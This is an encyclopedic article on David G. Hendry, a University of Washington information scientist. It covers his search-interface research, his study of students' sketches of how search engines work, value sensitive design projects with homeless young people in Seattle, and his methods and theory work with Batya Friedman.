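# David G. Hendry: information scientist and co-author of Value Sensitive Design

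## Hendry's career and his research on how people search for information

David G. Hendry is an information scientist at the University of Washington in Seattle who studies how people use information systems. Much of his work belongs to value sensitive design (VSD), an approach that accounts for the values of the people a technology affects at every stage of its design. Batya Friedman pioneered VSD in the 1990s, and she and Hendry wrote the book *Value Sensitive Design* (2019, second edition 2026). Earlier, he studied what a good search tool looks like and what people believe happens when they use one.

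The University of Washington Information School lists him as an associate professor and as an adjunct in the university's Department of Human Centered Design & Engineering. The Value Sensitive Design Lab, a group of researchers and designers at the university, lists him and Friedman as co-directors on its page *The Lab*. According to that page, he works on "skillful practice and value sensitive design". The School's biography still describes his studies of homeless young people as current, though his publications on them date from 2008 to 2017.

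A search for David G. Hendry's name mostly returns results about David F. Hendry, an econometrician whose work is unrelated. According to INET Oxford, David F. Hendry was professor of economics at Oxford from 1982 to 2018 and received a knighthood in 2009.

### Education and jobs

Hendry earned a BA in 1986 and an MSc in computing and information science in 1989, both at the University of Guelph in Canada, and a PhD in computer science in 1996 at the Robert Gordon University in Aberdeen. His first publication listed in dblp, the main computer science bibliography, is a 1990 paper on measuring how people navigate hypertext. From 1992 to 1995 he wrote mostly about spreadsheets, often with Thomas Green, who studied the psychology of programming.

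Spreadsheets are the most common form of end-user programming, which means programming by people who are not programmers. A spreadsheet shows numbers and hides the formulas behind them, so its author can have trouble explaining it to a colleague. One of Hendry and Green's papers proposed CogMap, a visual language for describing spreadsheets. Another examined what people who choose to use spreadsheets think of them. Nearly everything Hendry later wrote about search is also concerned with making hidden processes visible to the people who depend on them.

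Two official biographies differ on what Hendry did after his doctorate. According to the School's biography, he set up a User Experience Group in 1998 at Lycos, an early web search company, and studied how people used its search and communication products. According to an older page of the Value Sensitive Design Research Lab, the same group under its earlier name, he worked from 1997 at a start-up that sold collaborative filtering, a technique that recommends things to a person based on what people with similar tastes have liked. By this account, he stayed two years and then spent three as Manager of User Interface Research at Terra Lycos. Neither biography names the start-up. The dates don't quite match, since his two years there would have ended after the Lycos group was founded. They would if Lycos took over the start-up, but neither biography mentions a takeover. Either way, he had worked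 at consumer web companies for about five years when he joined the Information School in 2002.

### Search tools for people who change their plans

In his thesis, *Extensible information-seeking environments*, Hendry developed a user-interface architecture for building families of information retrieval applications, which are programs that find documents in a collection. Such an architecture provides a common set of parts and rules for joining them, so a developer can build several quite different search tools without starting each from scratch. "Extensible" means that the developer can add search techniques that nobody had in mind at the start. Hendry presented the architecture with David Harper at a retrieval conference in 1996, and in 2001 the two of them and Joemon Jose published another software framework for retrieval applications.

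In *An informal information‐seeking environment*, Hendry and Harper (1997) observe that many people search opportunistically, deciding on each step based on what the last one turned up. Many search systems, however, are over-determined, meaning that they fix the steps and their order in advance. Opportunistic searchers who use such systems often end up with poor search strategies. Hendry and Harper propose making systems less rigid rather than training searchers to plan better.

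Their interface gives the searcher an open surface for laying out queries, results and notes. It represents search techniques in a data-flow notation, a kind of diagram in which lines carry the output of one element into the next. For instance, someone could connect one query to two collections, place the two lists of results side by side, and leave another query half-written at the edge of the screen for later. Searchers organize their work by deciding where everything goes on the screen, and the arrangement records their plan and progress. The display gives more prominence to search material than to system controls.

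The program was called SketchTrieve, and *Modern Information Retrieval*, a standard textbook by Baeza-Yates and Ribeiro-Neto (1999), gave it its own section. They traced the idea to the observation that people use the layout of spreadsheet cells to organise their information, regardless of what the formulas require. They thought designers should adopt the canvas more widely, but they noted that SketchTrieve had not solved the problem of displaying many similar searches. A search often consists of a dozen queries that differ by a word or two, and it is hard to show a dozen nearly identical lists of results without overwhelming the searcher. They suggested stacks of cards from which the searcher pulls out a few to compare.

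Hendry and Harper expected that, with the elements of a search in view, opportunistic problem-solving "should be well supported". This expectation is reasonable, but it rests on the design rather than on a measured improvement in what people find.

Commercial web search instead settled on one short input field and one button. Eleven years later, Hendry and Efthimiadis (2008) offered an explanation in *Conceptual Models for Search Engines*, which describes the web search page as an oracle that hides its workings behind a vague promise to return the best documents. They call this vagueness a virtue under the circumstances, because the public is enormous and varied and users can easily switch to a competitor. But it also leaves users to guess how the search engine works, and they wanted to know what people guessed.

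### How students think search engines work

In the spring and autumn of 2003, Hendry and his colleague Efthimis Efthimiadis collected drawings from 232 students at the University of Washington. In an earlier conference paper, Efthimiadis and Hendry give the task as "draw a labeled sketch of how search engines work." The students had about ten minutes at the start of a class. Fifty-three were freshmen, 95 were undergraduates in informatics, and 84 were graduate students in information science or information management. The graduate students could be expected to do well, since they included doctoral students and people who would go on to teach others how to search.

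To score the drawings, the researchers made a reference model of 14 concepts that any textbook account of a search engine would contain. Six concern indexing, which the engine does before anyone types a query. It finds content, fetches pages with a program called a spider or crawler, extracts the words, builds an inverted index (a list of each word and the pages where it occurs), analyses the links between pages, and stores all of this. Four concern the searcher: the user, the need behind the search, the query and the results. The remaining four concern matching, in which the engine processes the query, compares its words with those of the pages, looks them up in the inverted index and ranks what it finds.

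Four coders then voted on whether each concept appeared in each sketch, casting 12,992 votes in all. On average, any two coders agreed 84 per cent of the time. That figure overstates the coders' reliability, because most concepts were missing from most sketches and two coders who simply voted "absent" would often agree. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, averaged 0.57, a level conventionally described as moderate. The researchers therefore counted a concept as present only if at least three of the four coders had seen it. Ties counted as absence, so scores for ambiguous drawings tend to be low.

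The average sketch contained about 4.5 of the 14 concepts. The median was 1 for freshmen, 4 for the informatics undergraduates and 6 for the graduate students. What people drew most was the part they could see from the outside: query, results, content, user. Link analysis, query processing and the lookup in the inverted index were among the rarest, although link analysis was the basis of PageRank, the method that distinguished Google from its rivals. Some sketches earned no points at all. One student wrote "Magic", another "I don't know", and somebody drew an octopus. (The chapter gives 25 such sketches in the text and 17 in a caption.)

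The students' mistakes are more informative than their scores. Some students placed Google at the centre of the web, with direct lines to every site. Others put the information inside the engine, as pages on bookshelves or answers computed in advance. Some included human editors who picked pages by legal and editorial standards, or engines that passed queries on to other engines. Many imagined that a program finds matches by reading through text letter by letter. Someone who pictures pages on bookshelves can't work out why a new page is missing from search results or why a deleted one still appears.

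Hendry and Efthimiadis concede that the task was demanding and probably underestimates what students know, since someone who draws a poor diagram might still reason well about a particular failed search. The instructions and the time allowed also varied slightly between classes. Courses in information science may not explain the rise from freshmen to graduate students, because the groups also differed in age and work experience. These doubts do not overturn the finding that even people training to be search professionals named, at the median, fewer than half the parts.

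A harder objection is that people don't need to understand search engines to use them, just as they drive cars without understanding engines. There was little evidence at the time that a better understanding helped people search better, and Hendry and Efthimiadis report it fairly. In 1996, Koenemann and Belkin had found that people retrieved more effectively when the interface showed them more of the matching process and let them control it, though this was on a specialised system. In 2001, Muramatsu and Pratt asked 14 people why the query "to be or not to be" returned nothing on one search engine. Only two came close to the answer, that the engine discarded very common words. But Muramatsu and Pratt added that they had no evidence that showing people how the engine processed their queries would improve their searches overall.

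So the case in the chapter rests more on citizenship than on efficiency. Public arguments about search quickly become technical. About twenty bloggers had made George W. Bush's official biography the top result for "miserable failure" by linking to it with those words, which appear nowhere on the page. A reader who does not know that links count towards ranking may well conclude that Google was making a political statement. A mother who puts family photographs on a "hidden" web page needs to know about spiders and about robots.txt, a file meant to keep them away but which they can ignore. Even experts cannot answer some questions. In January 2004 Google reported 97.8 million hits for "water" and 14.1 million for "water OR skiing", counts that cannot both be right. Hendry and Efthimiadis suspected that the cause was the way Google estimated hits, but they could not check because search companies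 keep their algorithms secret.

That secrecy leads to their most pointed claim, that it is in a search company's interest to give the public a biased picture of its operations, one that steers people towards behaviour that suits the company. Website owners want to know exactly how ranking works so that they can move up the results, and the companies have every reason to stop them. All their proposed remedies reflect this concern. They propose simulations of a search engine for the general public, similar to an interactive museum exhibit, and imagine a programming environment in which ordinary people could build their own engine, an idea for which they cite the 1997 article with Harper. They also want a public forum on search, run by a neutral body, with experts taking part. Finally, they would like search engines to have a diagnostic mode where a user could ask why a certain page did not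 make the first screen of results, though they advise the user to be sceptical of the answer.

Roth and Lee argued in 2002 that scientific literacy is something groups achieve together in the middle of a real dispute, and that testing people one at a time misses it. Hendry and Efthimiadis grant that this argument has merit, but they set the theoretical question aside. Their study measures what one person can draw alone in ten minutes, though the forum they propose fits Roth and Lee's view better than the view behind their own test.

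### Value sensitive design before Hendry

The chapter on search engines ends with fairness, autonomy and access to information, citing Friedman's work on them. Hendry had come to Seattle as a specialist in interfaces and search, and his first paper with Friedman dates from 2008, the same year as the chapter. By then VSD was well over a decade old. Friedman had developed it with Peter Kahn, a psychologist, and Alan Borning, a computer scientist. In June 2003, soon after Hendry's arrival, the three drafted what they described as its first overarching account.

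In *Value Sensitive Design*, Friedman, Kahn and Borning (2003) define a value as "what a person or group of people consider important in life". This definition covers morning tea and good manners as well as justice. In practice, the approach focuses on ethical values such as privacy, human welfare, informed consent and freedom from bias. They distinguish these from usability, which is how easy a system is to learn and operate. For example, a surveillance system can be easy to use and still violate the privacy of everyone it monitors.

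They also broaden the range of people a designer has to consider. Direct stakeholders are the people and organisations that interact with a technology or its output. Indirect stakeholders are those it affects even though they don't interact with it. For computerised medical records, the direct stakeholders are doctors, nurses, hospitals and insurers, and designers have usually thought about them. Patients are indirect stakeholders, and designers have often given their privacy too little thought.

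A VSD project combines three kinds of inquiry. In conceptual investigations, the team identifies the stakeholders and the values at stake, and defines those values precisely. In empirical investigations, it studies people, using any method from interviews to heart rate measurements. In technical investigations, it examines which values an existing design helps or hinders, or builds a new design that supports the values it has identified. The three have no fixed order, and each can send the team back to another.

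Friedman, the computer scientist Edward Felten and their colleagues had tried this on web cookies, the small files that a site stores on a visitor's computer. Drawing on the ethics of medical and psychological research, they split informed consent into five conditions: the site discloses what it is doing, the user understands, nobody coerces the user, the user is competent to decide, and the user has a clear chance to accept or refuse. They used these conditions to examine how Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer had changed between 1995 and 1999. The browsers had improved, but in 1999 they still accepted every cookie by default, without notifying the user.

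The team then redesigned Mozilla, the open-source version of Netscape. Each time a site set a cookie, a coloured entry appeared in a sidebar, red for third-party cookies and green for others, and users could click the entry to manage the cookie. User trials during the redesign showed that if a browser asks for consent too often, people stop reading and click automatically, so their agreement no longer means anything. The original analysis had not covered this problem, so the researchers added a sixth condition, minimal distraction, to their definition of informed consent.

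## Designing information systems with homeless young people

Hendry's longest application of VSD began in September 2007 in the University District, the Seattle neighbourhood beside his campus. His main collaborator was Jill Woelfer, who had lived there since 1995 and earned her doctorate at the Information School. The technology in their papers, such as MySpace pages and the mobile phones of 2010, is now out of date.

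According to a news item from the School, *Jill Palzkill Woelfer and David Hendry featured in UW Front Porch*, 200 to 300 young people were homeless in the district on any given night. Nine small agencies within eight blocks offered them meals, beds, health care, counselling and a place to rest. Woelfer and Hendry (2009), in *Stabilizing Homeless Young People with Information and Place*, explain that many of the young people had run away from abuse or had left foster care at 18 with nowhere to go. Without identity papers they could not use many government services, and some did not know how to apply for them. The agencies' staff and volunteers wanted to earn their trust, on the theory that a lasting relationship with a caring adult helps a young person leave the street. Some home owners believed that the agencies attracted homeless people and lowered property values. An information system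 that served one of these groups could easily hurt another.

### Flyers on folding tables

The researchers first visited four agencies at seven sites and collected 250 documents, mostly flyers and brochures. The agencies displayed these on folding tables and bulletin boards in no consistent order. The agencies shared their rooms with other groups, so volunteers had to set out the display when a drop-in opened and pack it away afterwards.

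Following VSD, Woelfer and Hendry also asked what the agencies valued, and they found a mismatch between those values and the flyers. At the evening meal, somebody wrote the menu on a whiteboard in beautiful script, as a fine restaurant might, out of respect for the diners. The flyers were hard to read, even harder to choose between, and conveyed little respect.

To find a better order, the researchers asked six supervisors to sort 91 of the documents into groups and name each group. They used the results to derive 15 headings, such as "Food", "Legal" and "Pet Care". Six other staff and volunteers then matched the headings to the groups, and all six agreed on 12 of the 15. No young people took part. The researchers thought the hour-long task would be too hard for most of them, and knew that they rarely consulted the displays without help.

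Young people had a say in the next step, for which Woelfer and Hendry made three short videos of possible displays: a wheeled case of sorted folders, a wall rack, and the "InfoBike", a large tricycle with an umbrella, folding chairs and a laptop. Reactions to the tricycle were mixed. One young person expected thieves to rob the rider and suggested a Taser. All six staff and volunteers gave the wheeled case 4 or 5 out of 5 on every question, while none of the eight young people who rated it gave it more than 2 for usefulness.

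Fatigue may explain some of that gap. Everyone saw the videos in the same order during a session of about 80 minutes, and the number of young people who answered fell from twelve for the first video to eight for the second and five for the third. Still, one of them gave a reason unrelated to fatigue: "Everyone wants to talk to me but I'm not here for their stuff." He wanted food or the internet, while better filing solved a problem that the staff had.

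Woelfer and Hendry first wanted to fix the system, but they came to doubt that they should. Professional-looking flyers might discourage volunteers from correcting them by hand. A clearer map might give volunteers and young people one less reason to talk. Computers would need electricity, upgrades and skilled staff, and the agencies had survived by depending on very little. The one change the researchers could point to happened on its own. After they had asked about the flyers, staff at one drop-in tidied the bulletin board and added headings.

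### The case for precaution

One of the flyers was a map of the agencies with their opening hours. The researchers decided against putting it online. In *Being Good at Doing Good*, Woelfer (2016) recalls their reasoning that a digital version would "potentially" make it easier for homeless young people to find services, but would "definitely" make it easier for pimps and abusive parents to find the young people.

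In a 2011 article, she and Hendry had argued more generally that when people's circumstances leave them vulnerable, designers should actively look for harms before intervening, avoid those they can and plan for the rest, and that sometimes they should build nothing. They did not propose keeping technology out of homeless communities, since they expected digital media to spread there whatever researchers did.

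The argument is good, but the example is weaker than Woelfer's "definitely" implies, because it rests on a scenario that the researchers wrote and thought through. Some of the agencies already had websites, so the added danger lay mainly in putting every location and opening time in one place. Leaving the map on paper also disadvantages newcomers who have not yet found an agency and so have no flyer.

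Beckman and Matthews (2020) later made a different choice in *Information Verification & Sharing*, a student project at the same School. They worked with the district's association of service providers to put information about services into an app called Strappd, and they also redesigned the paper sheet.

### A technology centre and phones that changed hands

In 2008 the researchers worked with homeless young people and an agency called Street Youth Ministries to set up a small community technology centre. A state grant paid for its computers. Woelfer helped teach a course there on using digital technology to find work, and about 100 young people took part over 18 months.

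Woelfer and Hendry's 2010 paper on the centre describes how the students used the computers to look for jobs, make videos about life on the street, tell stories using models of buildings and places, and build identities online. Its main idea is that the centre had to satisfy the demands of both life on the street, which required self-reliance and meeting basic needs each day, and work in the centre, which required following rules, getting on with adults and pursuing goals. A system designed only for work in the centre would suit the agency, but the young people would stop using it.

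For the next study, published in 2011, Woelfer and Hendry interviewed twelve people aged 19 to 29 about how they acquired and parted with phones, music players and wallets. The participants often gave up a device to meet an immediate need. One such need was goodwill, because a person who lends or gives things away can expect something back later. Most software of the time was designed on the assumption that a phone belonged to one person who would keep it, but the participants had reasons for parting with their devices that made sense to them.

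### Mobile phones and safety

The fullest example of the method is a study that Woelfer and Hendry carried out with Friedman, Amy Iverson and the mathematician Brian Gill. *Improving the Safety of Homeless Young People with Mobile Phones* (2011) reports that the team asked 43 people how a phone could help keep a homeless young person safe. Nineteen of them were homeless, 14 men and five women aged 19 to 32. The team treated these 19 as the main direct stakeholders because they would carry the phones. Four service providers, two university police officers and 18 members of the public represented the indirect stakeholders. The team met the members of the public at the district's annual street fair.

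The team left "safety" undefined so that participants could show what it meant to them. Each person first marked safe areas in green and unsafe areas in red on a map of the district. After a short survey, they wrote a story about a phone keeping a homeless young person safe, and then they discussed the subject. The young people held their discussions in groups at a drop-in.

The young people drew one map for day and one for night. They marked service agencies 32 times, 28 of them as safe, and churches 11 times, ten of them as safe. Every bar on the maps was marked as unsafe, and so was "frat row", where the student fraternities lived. Six of the seven maps that included the university campus, where the researchers worked, showed it as unsafe. The team had expected the night maps to show more danger. On those maps 42 per cent of features were marked as unsafe, against 29 per cent on the day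 maps, but the difference was not statistically significant.

In about half the stories, someone in trouble makes an ordinary call for help. The others are more useful to a designer. One woman wrote that a hitchhiker who holds a phone to her ear is less likely to attract a "weirdo", which works even if the phone is dead. A man described friends calling to warn him that the police were coming, in time for him to put his marijuana away. A service provider imagined a young woman photographing a man who harassed her where she slept and sending the picture to staff and the police. Two of the men thought a phone could make things worse. An expensive one might escalate a confrontation, and anyone who used one to report a crime might be beaten later for "snitching".

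These accounts contain several value tensions. The young people made no favourable remarks about the police on their maps, yet in their stories and discussions some would call 911 in an emergency. All the young women marked the agencies as safe, though they also complained about how particular staff treated them. The police officers disliked how some young people behaved but sympathised with their hard lives. Woelfer and colleagues prefer the word "tension" to "conflict" because a person can hold both views at once, and a design has to work for someone who does.

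From this material the team drew five openings for design:

| What participants described | What a design could offer |
|---|---|
| Friends who protect each other, in alliances that keep shifting | Groups of trusted contacts that are easy to change tactfully, with a way to broadcast warnings |
| Harassment and violence, including by police | Sound and video recording that reaches someone able to act on it |
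| Retaliation against people who call for help | A panic button that works without a glance at the phone |
| A distinct geography of safe and unsafe places | Location services with the information that poor and homeless people need |
| Trouble recharging a phone safely and without stigma | Power and wireless points that move around the district, perhaps on tricycles |

The location services fit poorly with the decision about the flyer. A map of places where homeless young people feel safe would also show others where to find them. One participant had said, "Letting people know where I feel safe, makes me feel less safe." The team acknowledged that such a service would bring out tensions with other groups, but did not resolve the problem.

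### Protecting participants, and what small samples can show

That remark also applies to research, and the team planned for it. Agency staff recruited the young people, who gave their assent orally so that no signature would identify them. Each received a $25 gift card. Participants could tell a true or invented story without saying which it was. One man retold the warning about the police as a tale of three little pigs, one of them a squatter. Three participants marked ordinary-looking spots on the map without explanation, and the researchers concluded that pressing for detail might make people stop talking. They had also learned to greet participants discreetly on the street so that bystanders would not guess how they knew each other.

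Because this protection allowed stories to be fiction, no one can use them to count how often the police harass people or how often a phone helps. The samples are also too small for that. Two officers from a campus force can't represent the police, and only a third of the people interviewed at the fair had dealt with homeless young people before. The team found no statistically significant differences between the groups' stories, but with groups this small, that is weak evidence that the stories were alike. The map figures count marks rather than people, and each young person drew two maps. The study does provide a list of situations that a designer of safety features should consider, several of which would be hard to think up in an office.

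Woelfer (2015), in *Next Steps for Value Sensitive Design*, notes that agencies had to approve her studies, and that one approval involved taking her fingerprints, but that nobody asked the young people as a group for their consent. She therefore had staff present her proposals to elected youth councils, which met without her and voted to approve every study.

She also responded to a criticism from Alan Borning, one of VSD's founders, and Michael Muller. They had objected, partly because of the 2010 paper on the technology centre, to quoting participants without their permission. For her dissertation she collected 129 drawings and stories about music, and the young people who made them gave explicit permission for their use in research and public exhibitions.

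### From social networks to design sessions

In 2012 Woelfer and Hendry published interviews with 23 young people, 11 women and 12 men, about MySpace and Facebook. The participants understood the benefits and dangers of these sites. Their main difficulty was that the same profile might reach relatives, friends from the street and a possible employer, and they might need to present themselves differently to each. The researchers recommended that the sites keep such audiences apart, and that agencies help young people stay in touch with the friends and relatives who were good for them.

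The following year Daisy Yoo and Alina Huldtgren, with Woelfer, Hendry and Friedman, published a method for designing with people who have no design training. They called it the value sensitive action-reflection model and tried it with homeless young people, service providers and police officers, who made paper and clay prototypes of phones that could improve safety. According to UXP2's *Value Sensitive Action Reflection Model*, participants start by making a prototype. The organisers then interrupt with a prompt and invite them to revise the prototype if they see a need.

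A stakeholder prompt is something a participant produced, such as a story about a phone and a dangerous situation. The 2011 team had planned to reuse its stories in this way. A designer prompt comes from the professionals, who in this case used one of the Envisioning Cards, a deck that Friedman, Hendry and others made to raise questions about values. The stories brought participants' experience of the street into the session, whereas with the cards alone they would only have been answering the designers' questions.

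### The Job Co-op

The last project, which Hendry led with National Science Foundation funding, aimed to help young people find work. Its abstract and final report are on Grantome, a database of research grants. According to the abstract, the team planned to develop a web application that would help young people build a suitable online identity, write a CV and apply for jobs. They would install it at a Seattle agency and evaluate how well it connected young people with employers.

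The team began with three workshops in which 32 homeless young people, case managers and other citizens discussed why it was hard to find and keep a job. They settled on three requirements that a website for CVs would have done little to meet: the work had to fit the lives of people without a home, workers needed coaching and emotional support, and the neighbourhood had to be willing to help.

In *U-District Job Co-op*, Hendry, Woelfer and Duong (2017) proposed a service through which neighbours and local businesses would offer homeless young people "mini-jobs", or small day-labour jobs. The service would be based at an agency, which would help both sides trust each other. The researchers compared the idea with six existing systems. They also asked homeless young people to build model streets from clay and cardboard and talk through finding a job with an imaginary mobile application. At a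 street fair, the team met about 200 people and collected responses from 71, who generally supported the idea strongly. However, the Co-op depends on people hiring strangers, which is much harder than approving of the plan at a fair.

The abstract had promised a working application and an evaluation, but the final report describes a "design vision" instead. The change was reasonable given what the workshops had revealed, but as a result nobody knows whether the Co-op would have found anyone a job. Woelfer warns other researchers that academics often test a prototype and then have no answer when a participant asks when the finished version will be ready, and that such disappointments can damage relations with the whole community.

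The technology centre fared better. It was still running in 2015, according to Woelfer, and other service providers had adopted its course. She and Hendry had published the course with agency staff and a homeless co-author. Woelfer credits the long commitment behind the centre, saying that staff and young people kept agreeing to new studies because they had benefited from earlier ones.

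## Setting out the theory and methods of value sensitive design

Woelfer and Hendry adapted their methods to each study, as did other VSD teams. VSD researchers published many separate projects, but for twenty years nobody surveyed their methods. Hendry's main contribution to VSD as a whole has been to help Friedman collect those methods and explain how they fit together. More recently, he has tried to define what kind of framework they form.

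### The Envisioning Cards and the survey of methods

Friedman made the Envisioning Cards in 2011 with Lisa Nathan, Shaun Kane and John Lin, and she and Hendry presented them in a 2012 paper. The deck has 32 cards under four headings: stakeholders, time, values and pervasiveness, which concerns what happens when a technology spreads. The "Political Realities" card, for example, comes under pervasiveness. Each card has a title and a picture on the front and a short design exercise on the back. Teams can use the cards to think of ideas or to criticise an existing design. According to VSD Lab's *About VSD*, people in East Africa have used them in designing national health care systems.

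The cards are one of 14 methods that Friedman, Hendry and Borning (2017), in *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods*, describe. They chose methods that researchers had invented for studying values in technology, or had changed substantially for that purpose, and they preferred those that several projects had refined. They also class each method by its purpose:

| Purpose | Methods |
|---|---|
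| Finding stakeholders and justifying their inclusion | Direct and indirect stakeholder analysis |
| Separating the values of the project, the designers and the stakeholders | Value source analysis |
| Widening the range of possible designs | Co-evolution of technology and social structure |
| Drawing out people's values and, in most cases, representing them | Value scenarios; value sketches; value-oriented interviews; scalable information dimensions; mock-ups, prototypes and field deployments; the value sensitive action-reflection model |
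| Analysing values | Value-oriented coding manuals; value dams and flows; the model for informed consent online; ethnographically informed inquiry |
| Several purposes | Envisioning Cards |

Some of these are familiar techniques with a new emphasis. "Scalable information dimensions", for instance, are interview or survey questions that vary one quantity at a time. A researcher might ask how comfortable someone would be with others searching public records by state, then by city, then by home address.

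"Co-evolution" means designing rules along with the technology. One team built a system for sharing knowledge inside a large software company, where employees worried about their reputations. The team let people post anonymously and also worked on management's policy about whether contributions would count in annual performance reviews.

A value scenario is a story about the wider and longer-term effects of using a technology. Alexei Czeskis and colleagues wrote about 20 of them before studying phone apps for the parents of teenagers. In one, a father secretly installs an app that lets him read his son's messages and listen through the phone's microphone. He finds nothing wrong with his son's behaviour but learns a great deal about his son's best friend, and wonders whether to tell the friend's parents. Then his son catches him, and their relationship never quite recovers. The friend is an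 indirect stakeholder, and a designer who thought only about parents and their own children could easily overlook him.

Value dams and flows is a method for choosing between designs. The team first discards any option that even a small share of stakeholders strongly object to; these objections are the dams. It then favours the remaining options that many people like, which are the flows. Researchers have set the threshold for a dam at roughly 7 to 10 per cent, so ten strong objections among 100 people would eliminate a feature that the other 90 wanted. One team showed patients mock-ups of ways to secure implanted heart devices, including a bracelet and a tattoo that carried the device's password, and used the method to rule out those the patients found objectionable.

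The procedure protects minorities from designs they can't accept, but it counts objections whether or not they are justified. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that the right threshold is an open question.

### The two editions of the book

MIT Press published *Value Sensitive Design: Shaping Technology with Moral Imagination* in May 2019. In it, Friedman and Hendry set out the theory and explain 17 methods, and experts from ten application domains report on their own practice. Friedman and Hendry also discuss open questions, such as how to investigate indirect stakeholders more deeply.

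The second edition of *Value Sensitive Design* (Friedman and Hendry, 2026) came out in March 2026, and 40 per cent of its material is new. It has 22 methods and 13 application domains. The new domains are bias in computing, materials and imagination, and technology policy. Eight instructional studios, which are practical exercises for classes and professional training, use 16 of the Envisioning Cards. Friedman and Hendry also use the example of robots in health care to explain conceptual, empirical and technical investigations.

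The five new methods come from several lines of work. Data statements describe the contents of a language data set, including whose speech or writing it contains. Diverse Voices gathers comments on a policy document from groups its drafters might otherwise miss. A values hierarchy connects a general value to more specific norms, and those norms to requirements an engineer can build to. The Security Cards combine VSD with security threat analysis, and the Metaphor Cards are another design toolkit.

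A team with 22 methods available needs a way to decide which to use and when. The second edition includes new theory about this decision, and Hendry had begun to develop that theory five years earlier.

### Three kinds of design knowledge

In 2021 Hendry, Friedman and Stephanie Ballard published a short article, with Hendry as first author, on how theory and practice are related in VSD. They distinguish three kinds of knowledge, borrowing part of the distinction from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle:

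- **Know-about** is theory. It consists of carefully defined general ideas about how technology and values affect each other.
- **Know-that** is translation between theory and practice. It tells designers what needs their attention, but not how to attend to it.
- **Know-how** is skill in taking action. It includes methods, toolkits and heuristics, which are rules of thumb drawn from experience.

Know-that contains two kinds of commitment. A theory-to-practice commitment turns an idea into something the team has to do. A practice-to-theory commitment is one to consider whether the team's findings call for a change in the theory.

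Hendry and his co-authors illustrate this with the distinction between direct and indirect stakeholders, which is know-about. The corresponding theory-to-practice commitment is to "legitimate" both groups, which means giving reasons for including them and bringing their interests into the design, with an analysis of possible harms and benefits. The commitment does not specify a method, so a team might use the stakeholder cards from the Envisioning Cards or stakeholder tokens, which Daisy Yoo developed to help people identify direct, indirect and excluded stakeholders and the relationships between them.

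One heuristic for the remaining choices is to begin a new project by analysing its stakeholders. Another, from the 2017 survey, is to list as many indirect groups as possible, then prioritise those that the technology affects strongly and large groups that it affects somewhat. Kari Watkins and colleagues identified bus drivers as an important indirect group when they analysed the stakeholders of a phone app for public transport passengers.

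A finding like that fits the existing theory, which already has a place for new roles. Others are harder to fit. Discussions of systemic racism in the United States suggested that designers should consider individual and community identity as well as a person's role. Arguments about the moral standing of wolves, rivers and mountains raise the question of whether stakeholders can be non-human. Hendry and his co-authors want to accommodate such cases through small, careful changes that keep the theory coherent.

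They describe the model as a working sketch and did not test it by observing design teams, so it shows how they think VSD should work but not how closely most projects resemble it. They close by asking which theory-to-practice commitments VSD projects regularly use and how designers arrive at them.

### Why VSD has no fixed sequence of steps

The article's main claim is that VSD is a formative framework, one that guides and bounds design work without prescribing a sequence of steps. The term "formative" comes from Jens Rasmussen and Kim Vicente, who studied how people work with complex technical systems. In their early work together, Hendry and Harper had similarly objected to search systems that fixed the searcher's steps in advance.

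A prescriptive framework sets out steps. The article's example is IEEE P7000, then a draft engineering standard for dealing with ethical concerns during system design. It placed specific methods within a waterfall model of software development, in which a team completes one stage before starting the next. This helps managers, who can schedule the steps, assign them and check that someone has carried them out.

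The disadvantage is that the steps may not suit the project. For example, the team that redesigned Mozilla's cookie handling extended its definition of informed consent after user trials. Under a strict waterfall process, the team would have fixed the definition before the trials began.

A descriptive framework, such as Katie Shilton's work on value levers, records what designers do. Value levers are features of a design situation that make designers reflect on values. A team can learn from such research what prompted others to reflect, but it still has to work out what to do next. Hendry and his co-authors see the different kinds of framework as complementary, since descriptive studies could reveal where designers misunderstand VSD.

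A formative framework lets the team adapt, but it demands more judgement and gives inexperienced designers less help than a list of steps would. It is also hard to audit. Hendry and his co-authors say that designers are faithful to a commitment when they engage with it critically, and that they may then decide not to apply it. This is sensible advice for a conscientious team, but an outsider has little basis for telling whether a team left out a commitment after careful thought or through carelessness.

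Shilton (2018), in *Values and Ethics in Human-Computer Interaction*, gives a reason to doubt that a complete set of steps is possible. Researchers had been studying the problem for more than 30 years, and would have demonstrated clear rules for avoiding biased design long ago if any existed. A partial procedure can still be useful, because a team short of time might do better with a few compulsory checks than with a framework it lacks the experience to apply.

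### Which values should prevail

In November 2016, 41 researchers met in Leiden for a week to discuss the next decade of VSD. *Eight grand challenges for value sensitive design from the 2016 Lorentz workshop* (Friedman, Harbers and colleagues, 2021) lists eight problems from the meeting: power, evaluation, the framing and prioritising of values, use in industry, technology policy, emotions, intelligent algorithms and value tensions. Small groups wrote the challenges, and in several of them they conceded points that critics had already made. Hendry helped to edit the collection.

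The philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits made perhaps the most basic criticism of VSD in 2011, that finding out what stakeholders value doesn't establish what they ought to value, or whose values should take priority when they conflict. A VSD team in Seattle's University District, for example, would treat the home owners who worried about property values as stakeholders and listen to them, but it would need a further moral argument to decide how much their property values should count against a young person's need for a bed. Critics say this argument has to come from an ethical theory, and that VSD does not supply one.

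*Capability Sensitive Design for Health and Wellbeing Technologies* repeated the objection in 2020, listing the missing justification for trade-offs among the three most prominent challenges to VSD. It proposes to fill the gap with the capability approach, an ethical theory about what people are actually able to do and be. In 2026, *A Novel Pathway for Integrating Ethics into Digital Technology Design* still described VSD's main limitation as its difficulty in distinguishing defensible values from user preferences.

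Value sensitive design offers some guidance on which values should count and how to handle conflicts between them. The 2017 survey's definition of a value adds "a focus on ethics and morality" to the earlier wording about what people consider important, so it does not treat every preference alike. Friedman and colleagues also advise designers to treat a value tension as a constraint on the design rather than a choice between two sides, since a better design can sometimes satisfy both. A project can also bring in its own ethical theory. Aimee van Wynsberghe, for example, applied care ethics to robots.

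These replies work best when a clever design is available. The Leiden group accepted that some value tensions cannot be resolved, and that VSD had paid too little attention to values with no common measure. It thought an ethical theory could make decisions more transparent and guard against relying too much on the preferences of designers or the most powerful stakeholders.

Adopting a single ethical theory for all VSD projects would create its own difficulty, though. Another Leiden group asked who would choose it and on what grounds. Ethical theories disagree about the cases in which a team most needs help. A reasonable minimum would be for each team to state the moral grounds for its trade-offs so that others can challenge them. The formative framework permits this but does not require it.

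### Whose values and whose voice

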